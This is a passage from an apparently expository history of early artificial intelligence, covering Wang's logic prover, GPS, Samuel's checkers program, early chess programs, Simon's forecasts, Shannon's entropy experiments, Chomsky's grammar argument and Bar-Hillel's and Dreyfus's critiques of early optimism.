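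Wang compared Newell, Shaw and Simon to people who take a butcher's knife to a chicken and fail to kill it. He acknowledged that they would find the comparison unfair because the two approaches were so different, but objected that they had shown heuristics to be superior only by comparing them with a very inefficient alternative. Davis (2011) adds in *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?* that Wang's program received only the statements of the theorems and was not designed to follow the style of Whitehead and Russell's proofs. It therefore could not contribute to a theory of how people find proofs, which was a large part of what Newell and Simon wanted.

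Wang's result was a stronger success for formal logic than the Logic Theorist's. His program was fast and complete, and it came from purely logical research done in the 1930s without computers in mind. His result also weakened the inference from the Logic Theorist to human thought. Wang showed that a machine could find these proofs by crossing out signs in a fixed order, so finding them did not require the intuition that the Logic Theorist had seemed to acquire. A machine that can follow such a procedure is not necessarily any closer to doing tasks for which nobody has one.

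Wang's work on the next five chapters of *Principia* gives more direct evidence that the problems were easy. These chapters deal with logic that includes "all", "some" and equality, for which Turing and Church had shown that no general decision procedure exists. An unfinished program proved 139 of the 158 theorems Wang counted there, and by November 1959 an improved version had proved all 158 in about four minutes.

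To his surprise, all 158 belonged to a small part of this logic that does have a decision procedure. Every formula in that part can be rewritten so that no "there is" governs a "for all". "Everybody likes someone" has this form, while "there is someone who likes everybody", as it stands, does not. Two of the ablest logicians of their time had filled five chapters without needing to go beyond this easier part, so proving their theorems could not show how a program would do outside it.

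Even in the decidable part of logic, some proofs required a lot of computation. Wang gave the program a formula with only three letters but thirteen signs for "if and only if". A truth table for it has eight rows, but the program's proof would have about 16,000 lines, because each of these signs splits a line in two. The calculation took almost half an hour, and Wang estimated that it would take five hours if the machine printed every step.

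Wang also tried to make a machine choose which theorems were worth proving. His second program generated formulas, tested them, and rejected those it could recognise as trivial. In an hour it tested about 14,000 formulas and kept about 1,000 theorems. Wang called the result disappointing because his tests for triviality were too crude. After a few hours the program had produced so much output that he did not try to analyse it. He had no definition of "interesting theorem" as good as his exact definition of "theorem".

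Wang nonetheless thought that machines might prove difficult new theorems "in the not too remote future", and that they would become useful sooner for filling in and checking the details of proofs that people had outlined. In lectures in July 1960 he called the results so far slight but "better than I expected", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Mathematician Cites Limits of Computers*. The newspaper reported that a newer IBM machine had solved 376 theorems from *Principia* in nine minutes, after Wang had spent seven hours putting them into code. *Principia* was already written in logical symbols, so coding its theorems was much easier than translating an English argument into logic.

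### Geometry and the General Problem Solver

Herbert Gelernter's Geometry Theorem Machine of 1959 also worked backwards from a theorem, but unlike the Logic Theorist, it used a diagram as a guide, as people do when proving theorems in school geometry. The program represented the diagram as coordinates for the points.

To prove that two angles are equal, the program could look for two congruent triangles that contain them, but a figure may include many pairs to try. The program checked each pair against the diagram and, if the sides were plainly unequal there, dropped the pair without searching for a proof. This is logically sound if the diagram satisfies the theorem's assumptions, because whatever follows from those assumptions must be true in every such diagram. But two lengths may be equal in one diagram by accident, so the program still had to prove any equality it found there.

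Reiter (1972), in *The Use of Models in Automatic Theorem-Proving*, treated the machine as the prototype of a prover guided by a model. A model here is a particular case in which the assumptions hold. Using one was an advance on matching the shapes of formulas, since the program could use some of what the formulas were about. Such models are easy to get in geometry, but it was not obvious where a program would get them for other subjects.

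The machine's most famous proof shows that if sides AB and AC of a triangle ABC are equal, the angles at B and C are also equal. It does this without drawing any extra line, by comparing the triangle ABC with the same triangle read in the order ACB. AB equals AC, AC equals AB, and BC equals CB, so the two readings are congruent and the angle at B equals the angle at C.

This proof goes back to Pappus, around the year 300. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had written that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed it, an error the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) pointed out in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Finding an old proof without being given it is still an achievement for a program, but the theorem is elementary, and the episode is poor evidence that machines were close to discovering new mathematics.

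Newell, Shaw and Simon designed their next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), to be more general. Its main method, means-ends analysis, compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks for an action that reduces it. If something prevents the action, removing that obstacle becomes a new goal.

One of its puzzles was the Towers of Hanoi, as a Taylor & Francis summary notes. Three discs lie on the left-hand peg of three, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to get them all to the right-hand peg by moving one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Means-ends analysis can proceed like this:

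1. The most important difference is that the large disc is on the wrong peg. The action that removes it is to move the large disc to the right.
2. The two smaller discs prevent this. The new goal is to get them both onto the middle peg.
3. To put the medium disc on the middle peg, the small one must first be out of the way, so the small disc goes to the right.
4. The medium disc goes to the middle, and the small disc goes on top of it.
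5. The large disc can now go to the right.
6. The medium disc has to follow, but the small one is on top of it. The small disc goes to the left, the medium disc to the right, and the small disc to the right.

This takes seven moves, the fewest possible. GPS also solved the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which a small boat has to take both groups across a river without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. That puzzle is more awkward for means-ends analysis because some crossings have to bring people back to the starting side, which temporarily increases the difference from the goal.

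The method of GPS did not depend on any one subject, which was a real advance over the Logic Theorist. But for each new puzzle, a person had to supply the objects, the permitted actions, the differences that mattered, and which actions affected which differences. In the terms of the Dartmouth proposal, a person had to write the precise description before the machine could start. GPS did not attempt to decide what belonged in that description, which is the hard part of many everyday problems.

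Newell and Simon compared the steps GPS took with those of a person thinking aloud. In 1961 they concluded, in a passage Dreyfus quotes, that GPS was "a rather good first approximation" to a theory of certain kinds of thinking. GPS set the pattern for artificial intelligence research for almost a decade, according to National Academies Press' *Allen Newell*.

In a December 1962 paper, Newell discussed problems in how the Logic Theorist, the chess program and especially GPS were organised, and wrote that most of these problems were "unsolved to some extent". The National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024) describes the rest of his career as an increasing effort to find and overcome the limitations that kept these early programs from becoming a general theory of the mind.

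### Samuel's checkers program

By 1955, Arthur Samuel of IBM had a program that played what he called "a fairly interesting game" of checkers. To choose a move, it worked out its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on, to a depth that depended on the position. It then scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of features such as the difference in pieces.

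Suppose move A allows two replies, which lead to positions worth +3 and −5, and move B allows two that lead to positions worth 0 and +1. A good opponent will choose the reply that leads to the lower value, so the program values A at −5 and B at 0, and plays B.

Samuel added two kinds of learning. In rote learning, the program stored positions it had met, with the scores it had computed for them by looking ahead. When a later search ended at a stored position, the program used the stored score, which already accounted for further moves. A three-move search that ended at a position scored by an earlier three-move search was in effect six moves deep.

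The other kind changed the weights in the formula. The program scored a position with the formula, scored it again by looking ahead, and compared the two. If the formula gave +2 and looking ahead gave −1, the formula had overrated the position, so the program adjusted the weights to rate similar positions lower. It could improve this way by playing against a copy of itself, without anyone marking its moves as good or bad.

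Turing had hoped for a machine that learns, and Samuel's program did improve with experience. But Samuel had supplied the list of features. The program could choose among them or find better weights for them, but it could not discover an aspect of the game that was missing from the list. The rules of checkers also let it simulate any line of play quickly and exactly, which is impossible for most of what people learn.

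Many accounts repeat the claim that the program beat a state champion. Dreyfus says only that it beat a *former* champion of Connecticut, and he gives no name, score or source. The claim usually refers to a single game against Robert Nealey in 1962. One win against a player with that reputation would be a considerable achievement for a program, but it does not establish that the program played at championship strength. The game also took place too late to have influenced the forecasts of the 1950s.

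### The first chess programs

Chess has many more possible moves at each turn than checkers, so looking ahead costs more. In a survey of the problem in 1955, Newell proposed ways of dealing with this, but thought the mechanisms so complicated that nobody could predict whether they would work. Three programs followed in quick succession, and Dreyfus collected the published record of how they played:

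| Program | Board | Recorded play |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 1956 | Six by six squares | Legal but poor; beat a beginner |
| Bernstein, 1957 | Full | Two "passable amateur games" |
| Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958 | Full | A handful of poor games; lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960 |

The Los Alamos chess program used no heuristics. Bernstein's program for the IBM 704 used them to discard unpromising moves before looking further. Newell, Shaw and Simon judged that these two programs and their own played mediocre chess of similar quality, using about the same amount of computing time.

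Dreyfus, a hostile critic, thought the only improvement was that a machine now played chess badly on 64 squares instead of 36. This understates the change. A full board offers more moves at every turn, so equal play in equal time means the heuristics helped. His evidence that the play was poor is much harder to dismiss, since a good part of it comes from the programmers. When Newell, Shaw and Simon published the design of their program in 1958, they wrote that the program was "not yet fully debugged" and that they could not say very much about its behaviour, though they thought it was good in the opening.

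The program's reputation improved faster than its play. The recorded games do not support Norbert Wiener's 1959 claim, made to a meeting of philosophers, that chess machines would answer a master's moves with the recognised textbook replies until some point in the middle game.

Simon later published a chess program that could find difficult winning combinations, but only when every move by the attacker gave check. A player in check has very few legal replies, so this restriction removes most of the search. It was not clear how the method would extend to quiet positions, where almost any reply is possible.

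### The forecasts and their grounds

On 14 November 1957, Simon spoke in Pittsburgh to the Operations Research Society of America, whose members apply mathematics to management and planning. He and Newell published the address in 1958 as *Heuristic Problem Solving* and described its content as their joint work. A recollection on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page wrongly dates the address to 1956.

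Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. He also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

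He also made a broader claim, without a date, that amounts to a forecast of general intelligence. He argued that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

Simon based the predictions on recent programs and the speed of progress. He did not match each prediction to a program, but the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) mention at least one for each. For chess, he had several computers that knew "the rudiments" and one that played "a pretty fair game of checkers". For mathematics, he had the Logic Theorist, and for psychology, its use in predicting how people behave when they look for proofs. For music, he had the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois, which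 composed counterpoint that "a competent judge" had told him was aesthetically interesting.

The forecasts went beyond existing results by very different amounts. The music forecast was for more and better music of a kind that at least one listener already found interesting. The chess forecast went from the rudiments of the game to the world championship. The mathematical forecast went from known theorems, which the designers had chosen for the program, to a new theorem that mathematicians would consider important. Wang's disappointing attempt to make a machine select interesting theorems was an early sign of how much harder the requirement of importance made the task.

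Simon explained why he expected rapid progress by dividing problems into two kinds. Well-structured problems are those that people can state explicitly and in numbers and solve by known, practicable computation. Ill-structured problems involve words instead of numbers, have vague goals, or lack a practicable procedure. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy faces an ill-structured problem. Operations research had made little progress with such problems, but Simon believed that heuristic programs were beginning to solve them. He warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few".

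Wang's work weakened the most important of these examples, the Logic Theorist. The program had seemed to solve a kind of problem for which no practicable procedure existed, but within a year of the address Wang had a procedure that took seconds. The goal was also well defined, since a program can check mechanically whether a string of symbols is a proof. Apart from containing no numbers, the theorems were well-structured problems that nobody had yet solved efficiently by machine. Proving them therefore gave little reason to expect that the same heuristics would work on ill-structured problems, such as drafting a policy on sick leave.

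In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon repeated the forecasts about mathematics and music and made a stronger claim. Based on their experience with logic and chess, they wrote that "only moderate extrapolation is required" from existing programs to reach the necessary problem-solving power. That experience consisted of the 38 theorems and a chess program they had not finished debugging. To call the extrapolation moderate, they also needed a scale for measuring the distance from those programs to an important theorem, and they had none. They were using the continuum view to make forecasts.

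In an article published in 1960, Gelernter extrapolated from his own geometry program. He recalled that three years earlier most people had thought it would not exist by then. Now, he wrote, hardly an expert would dispute that "machines will be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years hence", which meant 1963. His evidence was the program and the sceptics' mistake about it. But they had been wrong about geometry, where a program can use a diagram to reject most false goals quickly. Theorems about all whole numbers often require induction, which means proving that a property holds for the first number and that, if it holds for any number, it also holds for the next. Wang noted that a program would have to choose the formula to use for induction, and he could suggest only some obvious ones to try first.

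The broadest forecast with a date came in 1965, when Simon wrote in a book on automation and management that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He based it on the whole line of work on heuristics rather than on any single program. He had come to regard heuristics as "the integral core of human problem-solving processes" (quoted by Dreyfus). If that was right, the remaining work was what Armstrong and colleagues call "grind", in this case finding more heuristics of a kind that researchers already understood. The programs up to 1961 had tested this assumption only on problems that a person had first put into exact symbols and rules.

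## Information theory applied to language and psychology, 1951-1966

While Newell and Simon were writing programs based on formal logic, other researchers were trying out information theory on subjects outside communication engineering. Shannon himself extended his 1948 work, in which he had used letter and word statistics to imitate English.

### Guessing the next letter

Shannon first estimated the entropy of English at about 2.3 bits per letter, counting only structure that extends over eight letters or fewer. He could not calculate the effect of longer structure because the available tables of letter sequences only went up to three letters. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* he used a person instead of the tables, because anyone who can finish a familiar phrase or correct a misprint has an enormous implicit knowledge of the statistics of English.

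In the simplest version of the experiment, a person guesses an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, counting the space as a letter. After a wrong guess, the experimenter gives the right letter and the person moves on to the next. In one passage of 129 letters, the person guessed 89 correctly. Most of the mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where many continuations were possible. After "a small oblong reading", the person guessed every letter of "lamp".

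When a person guesses a text letter by letter, the experimenter can write a dash for each correct guess and keep only the letters the person missed. This reduced text contains as much information as the original, because an identical twin who always guessed the same way could fill in the dashes. Predicting a text well is therefore a way of compressing it, and how well people guess puts limits on its entropy.

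To find these limits, Shannon had people keep guessing until they got each letter right, and counted the guesses. In one sample of 102 letters, 79 took a single guess and only eight took more than five. A simplified case shows how the counts lead to a range. If an ideal guesser needs one guess for 80 per cent of letters and two guesses for the rest, the text could be of either of these kinds:

- At every point, one letter has a probability of 0.8 and another has 0.2. The entropy is 0.72 bits per letter.
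- At 60 per cent of points the next letter is certain, and at the other 40 per cent two letters are equally likely. The entropy is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 bits per letter.

The counts are the same in both cases, so they show only that the entropy is between 0.4 and 0.72 bits. In general, if q₁ is the share of letters that take one guess, q₂ the share that take two, and so on, Shannon proved that

Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ entropy ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

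He took his samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and varied how much of the preceding text the person could see. He calculated the first two rows below from frequency tables, and the others come from the guesses:

| Preceding letters the person knew | Right at the first guess | Entropy, bits per letter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 3.2 to 4.0 |
| 1 | 29% | 2.5 to 3.4 |
| 2 | 36% | 2.1 to 3.0 |
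| 3 | 47% | 1.7 to 2.6 |
| 14 | 60% | 1.2 to 2.1 |
| 100 | 80% | 0.6 to 1.3 |

Shannon concluded that ordinary literary English has an entropy of roughly one bit per letter. This raised his estimate of its redundancy from about 50 per cent to about 75 per cent.

The figures are rough. Shannon proved that both limits must fall steadily as the person sees more text, but his measured upper limit went from 2.2 to 2.8 and then to 1.8 as the number of known letters rose from five to seven. He blamed the small samples. His proof of the lower limit also assumes an ideal guesser, although he thought the resulting error was more than offset elsewhere. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, pointed out that, except in special cases, limits based on guessing never converge on the true value, however long the experiment lasts. They instead had people bet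 on the next letter, so that the size of each bet showed the person's confidence.

Predicting English from a table of three-letter frequencies leaves about 3.1 bits of uncertainty per letter, while a reader who has seen the previous hundred letters is uncertain by only about one bit. Shannon measured this gap but did not find a way to close it, because a reader's knowledge of English is not a formal model. His result gave statistical methods a target, as channel capacity had given engineers one.

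### Bits in movement and memory

Psychologists had meanwhile begun to treat people as communication channels. In 1952 the British psychologist W. E. Hick reported that people's reaction time rises with the information in the choice, so each doubling of the number of equally likely options adds about the same delay. Fitts (1954), in *The Information Capacity of the Human Motor System*, looked for a similar rule for movement.

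Fitts asked sixteen men to tap two metal plates alternately with a stylus, as fast as they could without missing. He varied the width of the plates, W, and the distance between their centres, A. He measured the difficulty of each movement in bits:

difficulty = log₂(2A/W)

A wide plate tolerates more variation in where the stylus lands, as a channel may tolerate some noise. If the arm has a fixed capacity in bits per second, only the ratio of distance to width should affect the time. In the following four conditions 2A/W is 16, which makes the difficulty four bits:

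| Plate width | Distance | Time per movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 in | 2 in | 0.39 s |
| 0.5 in | 4 in | 0.37 s |
| 1 in | 8 in | 0.36 s |
| 2 in | 16 in | 0.39 s |

The longest of these movements covers eight times the distance of the shortest but takes the same time. With the narrowest plates, each doubling of the distance added one bit of difficulty and 0.09 to 0.15 seconds. The men worked at 9.4 to 11.5 bits a second in every condition except the easiest of the sixteen, where they worked at 5.6. A stylus sixteen times as heavy slowed them by only about 7 per cent in the hardest condition.

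Psychologists now usually write Fitts's law as T = a + b log₂(2A/W), where T is the time, A is the distance to the target, W is the target's width, and a and b are constants measured for the task. Designers still use it to compare ways of pointing at things on a screen. But the rate was less constant in another of Fitts's tasks, moving washers from one pin to another, where it ranged from 7.5 to 10.4 bits a second. In 1964, Fitts and Peterson described the constant only as "analogous to" a person's capacity. The law is a reliable rule about aimed movements whether or not the arm is really a channel. But two lengths describe the task almost completely, which is true of few other things people do.

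Information theory did not fit memory so well. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) began with experiments in which people identified a single tone, taste or position. Listeners never confused two or three tones of different pitch, but made many mistakes with fourteen. However many tones the experimenter used, the answers carried at most about 2.5 bits, enough to tell six tones apart. The limit was 2.3 bits for loudness and 1.9 for saltiness. It averaged 2.6 bits, or between six and seven categories, across all the qualities Miller listed. He thought channel capacity was a valid way to describe people doing this task.

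He then tried the same idea on immediate memory. People can repeat about seven decimal digits, and each digit carries 3.3 bits, for a total of about 23. A word drawn at random from a list of a thousand carries about 10 bits. If memory holds a fixed number of bits, people should remember only two or three such words, but 23 binary digits, which carry one bit each.

The experiment contradicted both predictions. People remembered about five words (50 bits) and about nine binary digits (9 bits). Miller concluded that immediate memory holds a roughly fixed number of "chunks", his name for familiar units, and that the number of bits in each chunk hardly matters.

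People can therefore remember more by learning larger chunks. Nobody in the experiment could repeat the eighteen binary digits 101000100111001110 after hearing them once. But someone who has learned to read 000 as 0, 001 as 1, and so on up to 111 as 7 can regroup them as 101 000 100 111 001 110 and remember 504716. The psychologist Sidney Smith practiced schemes like this until he could repeat about 40 binary digits.

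The finding limits what Shannon's measure can explain. An experimenter can calculate the bits in a list from the list and the set it came from, but the number of chunks depends on what the person has learned. Miller admitted that psychologists were not very definite about what counts as a chunk, since five short words could equally be counted as fifteen speech sounds. He still thought information theory held great promise for the study of learning and memory.

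### Shannon's warning

Shannon was less hopeful. In 1955 the chairman of an American engineers' group on information theory had asked in its newsletter whether the group should extend its interests to management, biology, psychology and linguistics. Shannon (1956) replied in *The Bandwagon* that information theory had perhaps "been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments". Scientists in many fields were taking it up, partly because it was new and linked to fashionable subjects such as computing machines. He feared that this "somewhat artificial prosperity" could collapse overnight once people realised that words such as "information" and "entropy" do not solve every problem.

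Shannon gave a reason to doubt that early success predicts more: "Seldom do more than a few of nature's secrets give way at one time." He argued that the core of information theory is a branch of mathematics, and its theorems are certain only for things that satisfy their assumptions. Only experiments under many conditions can establish that a person sometimes behaves like an ideal decoder. Shannon expected many of the concepts to prove useful in other fields and called some results already quite promising, but he thought each new application would need its own slow testing.

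Shannon had signed the Dartmouth proposal a year earlier, but his warning makes it hard to count him among those who thought his theory's success in engineering proved it would work in other fields.

The enthusiasm in psychology faded within a couple of decades. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist who had attended a weekly seminar on information theory at MIT in the early 1950s, argued in 2003 that Shannon's measure leaves out relations between stimuli that he considered central to psychology. The measure depends only on a list of probabilities, so exchanging one symbol for another does not change it. That suits an engineer, who does not care which signals pass along the line. But the tones in a listening experiment are higher or lower, and closer together or further apart. A listener's judgement of one tone depends on the tone before it, strongly if the two are close and hardly at all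 if they are far apart.

Luce also noted the psychologist Donald Laming's objection that channel capacity, as Shannon defined it, applies to very long strings of signals coded together, while people in experiments usually respond to signals one at a time. *From Efficient Coding to Information Gain* mentions the further difficulty of connecting uncertainty with how good or bad the possible outcomes are. For example, a coin toss carries one bit whether the stake is a penny or a house.

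### Chomsky and nested sentences

The American linguist Noam Chomsky argued that statistical imitation of English was limited in principle. He published the argument in *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956), in the same issue of an information theory journal as Newell and Simon's paper on the Logic Theorist, and developed it in *Syntactic Structures* (1957).

Chomsky argued against the finite-state model, a device with a fixed number of internal states. It produces a word each time it moves from one state to another, and its current state is its only record of the earlier words. Shannon's word-pair process is a model of this type, with one state for each word in the vocabulary. Tables of triples or longer sequences need more states, but still a finite number.

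Consider the sentence "If either the pump fails or the valve sticks, then the alarm rings." The word "if" requires a later "then", and "either" requires a later "or". The inner pair has to close before the outer pair, and any number of words can come between the two halves of a pair. Speakers can also put one such construction inside another. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose a sentence opens three constructions, one inside another, and each begins with "if" or "either". There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns of opening words.
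2. Each pattern requires its own sequence of closing words, in reverse order.
3. A device with only seven states must be in the same state after at least two of the eight patterns. From then on it will allow the same endings for both, so it will either accept a wrong ending or reject a right one.
4. With n openings there are 2ⁿ patterns. Whatever the number of states, some depth of nesting requires more.

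If English allows nesting of any depth, no finite-state model can generate all its grammatical sentences and nothing else. In that case, extending Shannon's tables would never produce an exact grammar of the whole language. That would take a different kind of device, such as one whose memory grows as constructions open and shrinks as they close.

The condition about depth matters because people cannot follow much nesting. "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped" is grammatical but almost unreadable with only two levels of nesting. A finite-state model can handle any fixed depth, although each further level doubles the number of patterns it has to distinguish. So for the sentences people actually use, the argument is compatible with diminishing returns. Chomsky thought an artificial limit on depth would make the grammar hopelessly complicated and hide the simple rule behind it. That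 is a good reason for a linguist to reject finite-state models, but it matters less to an engineer who wants to predict the next letter.

The proof also concerns which sentences are possible, while prediction depends on which are likely. A model that misjudges rare, deeply nested sentences can therefore still predict ordinary text well. The proof does not apply to every statistical model either, since one can attach probabilities to rules that allow unlimited nesting.

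In 1957 Chomsky added a broader argument against statistics. He compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. Only the original is grammatical, but neither had ever appeared in English, so he concluded that any statistical model would rule out both equally. This is true of a table of word-sequence counts, where both are zero. But a model that groups words into classes could have learned that adjectives usually come before nouns and verbs before adverbs, and would then rate the original as more likely. Many linguists still took the two arguments together as a reason to abandon statistics, and statistical methods did not become prominent again in the study of language until the 1970s and 1980s.

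### The demonstration of 1954

Machine translation was a practical test of the early hopes. Weaver had proposed both logical and statistical methods in 1949, but the first public success relied on handwritten rules. On 7 January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters in New York a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed in the sentences. One translation read "We transmit thoughts by means of speech", and many of the others were about chemistry.

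The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. The dictionary gave each Russian word one or two English equivalents, along with code numbers that determined when a rule applied. One rule reversed the order of two words. The Russian for "major general" is literally "general major", so a code on "major" made the machine check the code on the word before it and then swap the two words. Other rules chose between two equivalents based on a neighbouring word, or inserted or omitted a word.

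The organisers had picked the sentences in advance and fitted the vocabulary and rules to them. The demonstration therefore showed that a computer could carry out a translation procedure, which was new to the public, but it did not test the procedure on sentences its designers had not seen. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown group, predicted that machines might be translating in important fields of several languages within five years, perhaps three.

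In June 1952, Bar-Hillel was probably the only person in the world working more than half-time on machine translation. By the end of 1958, the equivalent of 200 to 250 people worked on it full-time, at a cost of about three million dollars a year. Bar-Hillel (1960) gives these estimates in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, based partly on his visits to most of the American research centres.

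### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel agreed that machine translation had made a good deal of progress, but thought that this progress had misled people. Researchers had solved a large number of problems quite easily, and an expert could often make sense of what their machines printed, so many of them felt that a working system was nearly ready. But the problems they had solved, Bar-Hillel wrote, were "many but just the simplest ones", and the few that remained were very hard. One Georgetown group was still claiming that fully automatic, high-quality translation from Russian was close. Bar-Hillel offered to find printed Russian sentences that its program would turn into gibberish or, worse, into sensible English with the wrong meaning.

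Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave his main argument in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. In his example, a small boy looks for his toy box and finally finds it. Bar-Hillel argued that a machine could not translate the sentence "The box was in the pen" in this story.

In "The box was in the pen," "pen" can mean a writing instrument or a small enclosure where children play, and most languages have different words for the two. Any reader knows at once that it means the playpen, because the reader knows roughly how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are, and that a thing has to be smaller than whatever it is in. Neither the sentence nor a dictionary contains this knowledge. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program would enable a computer to choose the right meaning.

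Weaver had expected a wide enough window of surrounding words to settle such cases. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for an intelligent reader, who already has the knowledge needed to interpret the words. A program might get this sentence right by linking "toy" with "playpen", but he expected any such trick to fail on the next example. "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words, but only the first is about a writing pen. A method that only notes which words occur together must give the same answer for both.

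Colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them instead of storing them. He conceded that a machine might do the same, but objected that nobody had seriously proposed how to make it draw these inferences when a person would. That was a fair description of the field in 1960, but it is weak support for the word "imaginable", because the lack of a proposal at the time does not show that none is possible.

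Bar-Hillel also explained why partial success looks greater than it is. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have a few tens of thousands of possible combinations of English renderings, because some of its words can be translated in several ways. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three renderings each, 81 combinations remain. The program has eliminated more than 99 per cent of the combinations, so the work seems almost finished. But if every combination is equally likely, the uncertainty in Shannon's units has dropped only from about 15 bits to a little over 6, which is still enough to ruin the sentence.

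Bar-Hillel thought that the best methods of the time left at least five or six words unsettled. He said that expecting to settle the rest with only slight extra effort was a case of the "80% fallacy", a term he took from other researchers. In his view, the last 20% would take many times the effort of the first 80%, "with a few percent remaining beyond the reach of every conceivable effort".

He did not know how often sentences like the one about the box occur, and was willing to believe that a whole scientific article might contain none. His argument therefore counts against machines that match a qualified translator without human help, but does not rule out less ambitious ones. He recommended that machines produce drafts for a human editor and show several renderings wherever they could not decide. He opposed having them print only the most frequent rendering, because mistakes would be hard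 to notice in the smooth text.

### The ALPAC report

In 1964 the American agencies funding the research asked for an independent judgement, and the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, chaired it. The committee published its report, *Language and Machines*, in 1966.

The committee found no shortage of human translators. It defined machine translation as turning machine-readable text into a useful translation without human translating or editing. It concluded that nobody could do this for general scientific text, and saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of it. In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown project had tried to produce useful translations but needed human editors to correct them. The corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human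 translations. The committee printed samples of early machine output and called such translations of simple or selected texts "deceptively encouraging".

These findings support Bar-Hillel's account of what had happened, but not his stronger claim that the goal was unattainable. The committee compared costs and quality in the 1960s, and poor results after a decade could mean either diminishing returns or a discontinuity. It recommended that the government fund computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science and not judge it by any early contribution to translation. It also recommended work on faster and cheaper human translation, including machine aids for translators. But the report is best known for ending most government support for machine translation in the United States.

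## The argument that early success proves little, 1960-1972

Bar-Hillel complained that machine translation researchers had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones. The same complaint applies to any field in which people begin with what they can already do. The mistake that tends to follow is to treat a limited early success as evidence that the whole project will succeed. According to Dreyfus, who took up the argument, Bar-Hillel named this the "first-step fallacy" in the 1960s. The early progress may be real, but it gives no reason to think that more of the same work will achieve the final goal.

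The fallacy is easy to miss because "first step" seems only to describe what someone has done, but it also implies that further steps of the same kind lead to the goal, which is the point in dispute.

Brey (2001) reports in *Hubert Dreyfus* that many researchers expected a machine as intelligent as an adult within a few decades, because of the digital computer and breakthroughs in information theory and formal logic. If Bar-Hillel was right, those breakthroughs alone could not support that expectation.

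### Dreyfus's evidence from four fields

In the early 1960s Dreyfus taught theories of knowledge and perception at MIT, where his students told him that computers had made those theories obsolete. His brother Stuart worked at RAND, which hired Dreyfus as a consultant to assess the work of Newell and Simon. Newell and Simon vigorously criticised his report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, and Brey notes that RAND released it in 1965 over their objections.

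Dreyfus thought that the whole field followed one pattern. An early, dramatic success came from doing simple tasks easily, or complex tasks badly. After it came "diminishing returns, disenchantment, and, in some cases, pessimism". He looked for this pattern in four fields:

| Field | Early success | Position by 1965, according to Dreyfus |
|---|---|---|
| Game playing | Samuel's checkers program; legal chess on a small board | No program played even amateur chess |
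| Problem solving | The Logic Theorist and GPS | Nobody had reported progress on the problems of organisation that Newell described in 1962 |
| Translation | A mechanical dictionary in 1954 | No program could reliably choose the right equivalent from the context |
| Pattern recognition | None that came easily | Programs read a few simple patterns, mostly by features that people had chosen for them |

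The strongest evidence came from machine translation. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on it in ten years, and some of the researchers had lost hope. Anthony Oettinger of Harvard, who had built that first mechanical dictionary, called the outlook for fully automatic, high-quality translation "grim". His laboratory stopped working on Russian to concentrate on English syntax.

Pattern recognition is a weaker example, because it had no easy success to begin with. Some later work was good, including a program that transcribed hand-sent Morse code and others that learned to recognise hand-printed letters. But in a survey that Dreyfus quotes, Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser wrote that no current program could generate its own test features. Dreyfus allowed one partial exception, a program by Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler that generated its own features but had learned only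 five letters. This is evidence that some problems were hard from the start, rather than that early success had misled anyone about them.

Forecasts for machines that read print were repeatedly too optimistic. In 1957 Edwin Reifler predicted that in about two years a device would be able to read a whole page at a glance. In 1959 Bar-Hillel, who collected failed forecasts, reported that the best estimates put a reliable and versatile reading machine about five years away. In 1963 Oettinger expected such machines to handle only very uniform material, such as typewritten pages, for the foreseeable future.

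Dreyfus emphasised that he was measuring the field against its own researchers' expectations, not outsiders'. This was fair to the researchers, but a missed forecast does not show that progress has stopped, because a field can improve every year and still disappoint people who expected too much.

### The tree and the moon

In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman published *Computers and Thought*, an anthology of early papers on artificial intelligence. They defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards a flight to the moon. The man is several metres closer, but he can climb no further than the top of the tree, and climbing teaches him nothing about rockets.

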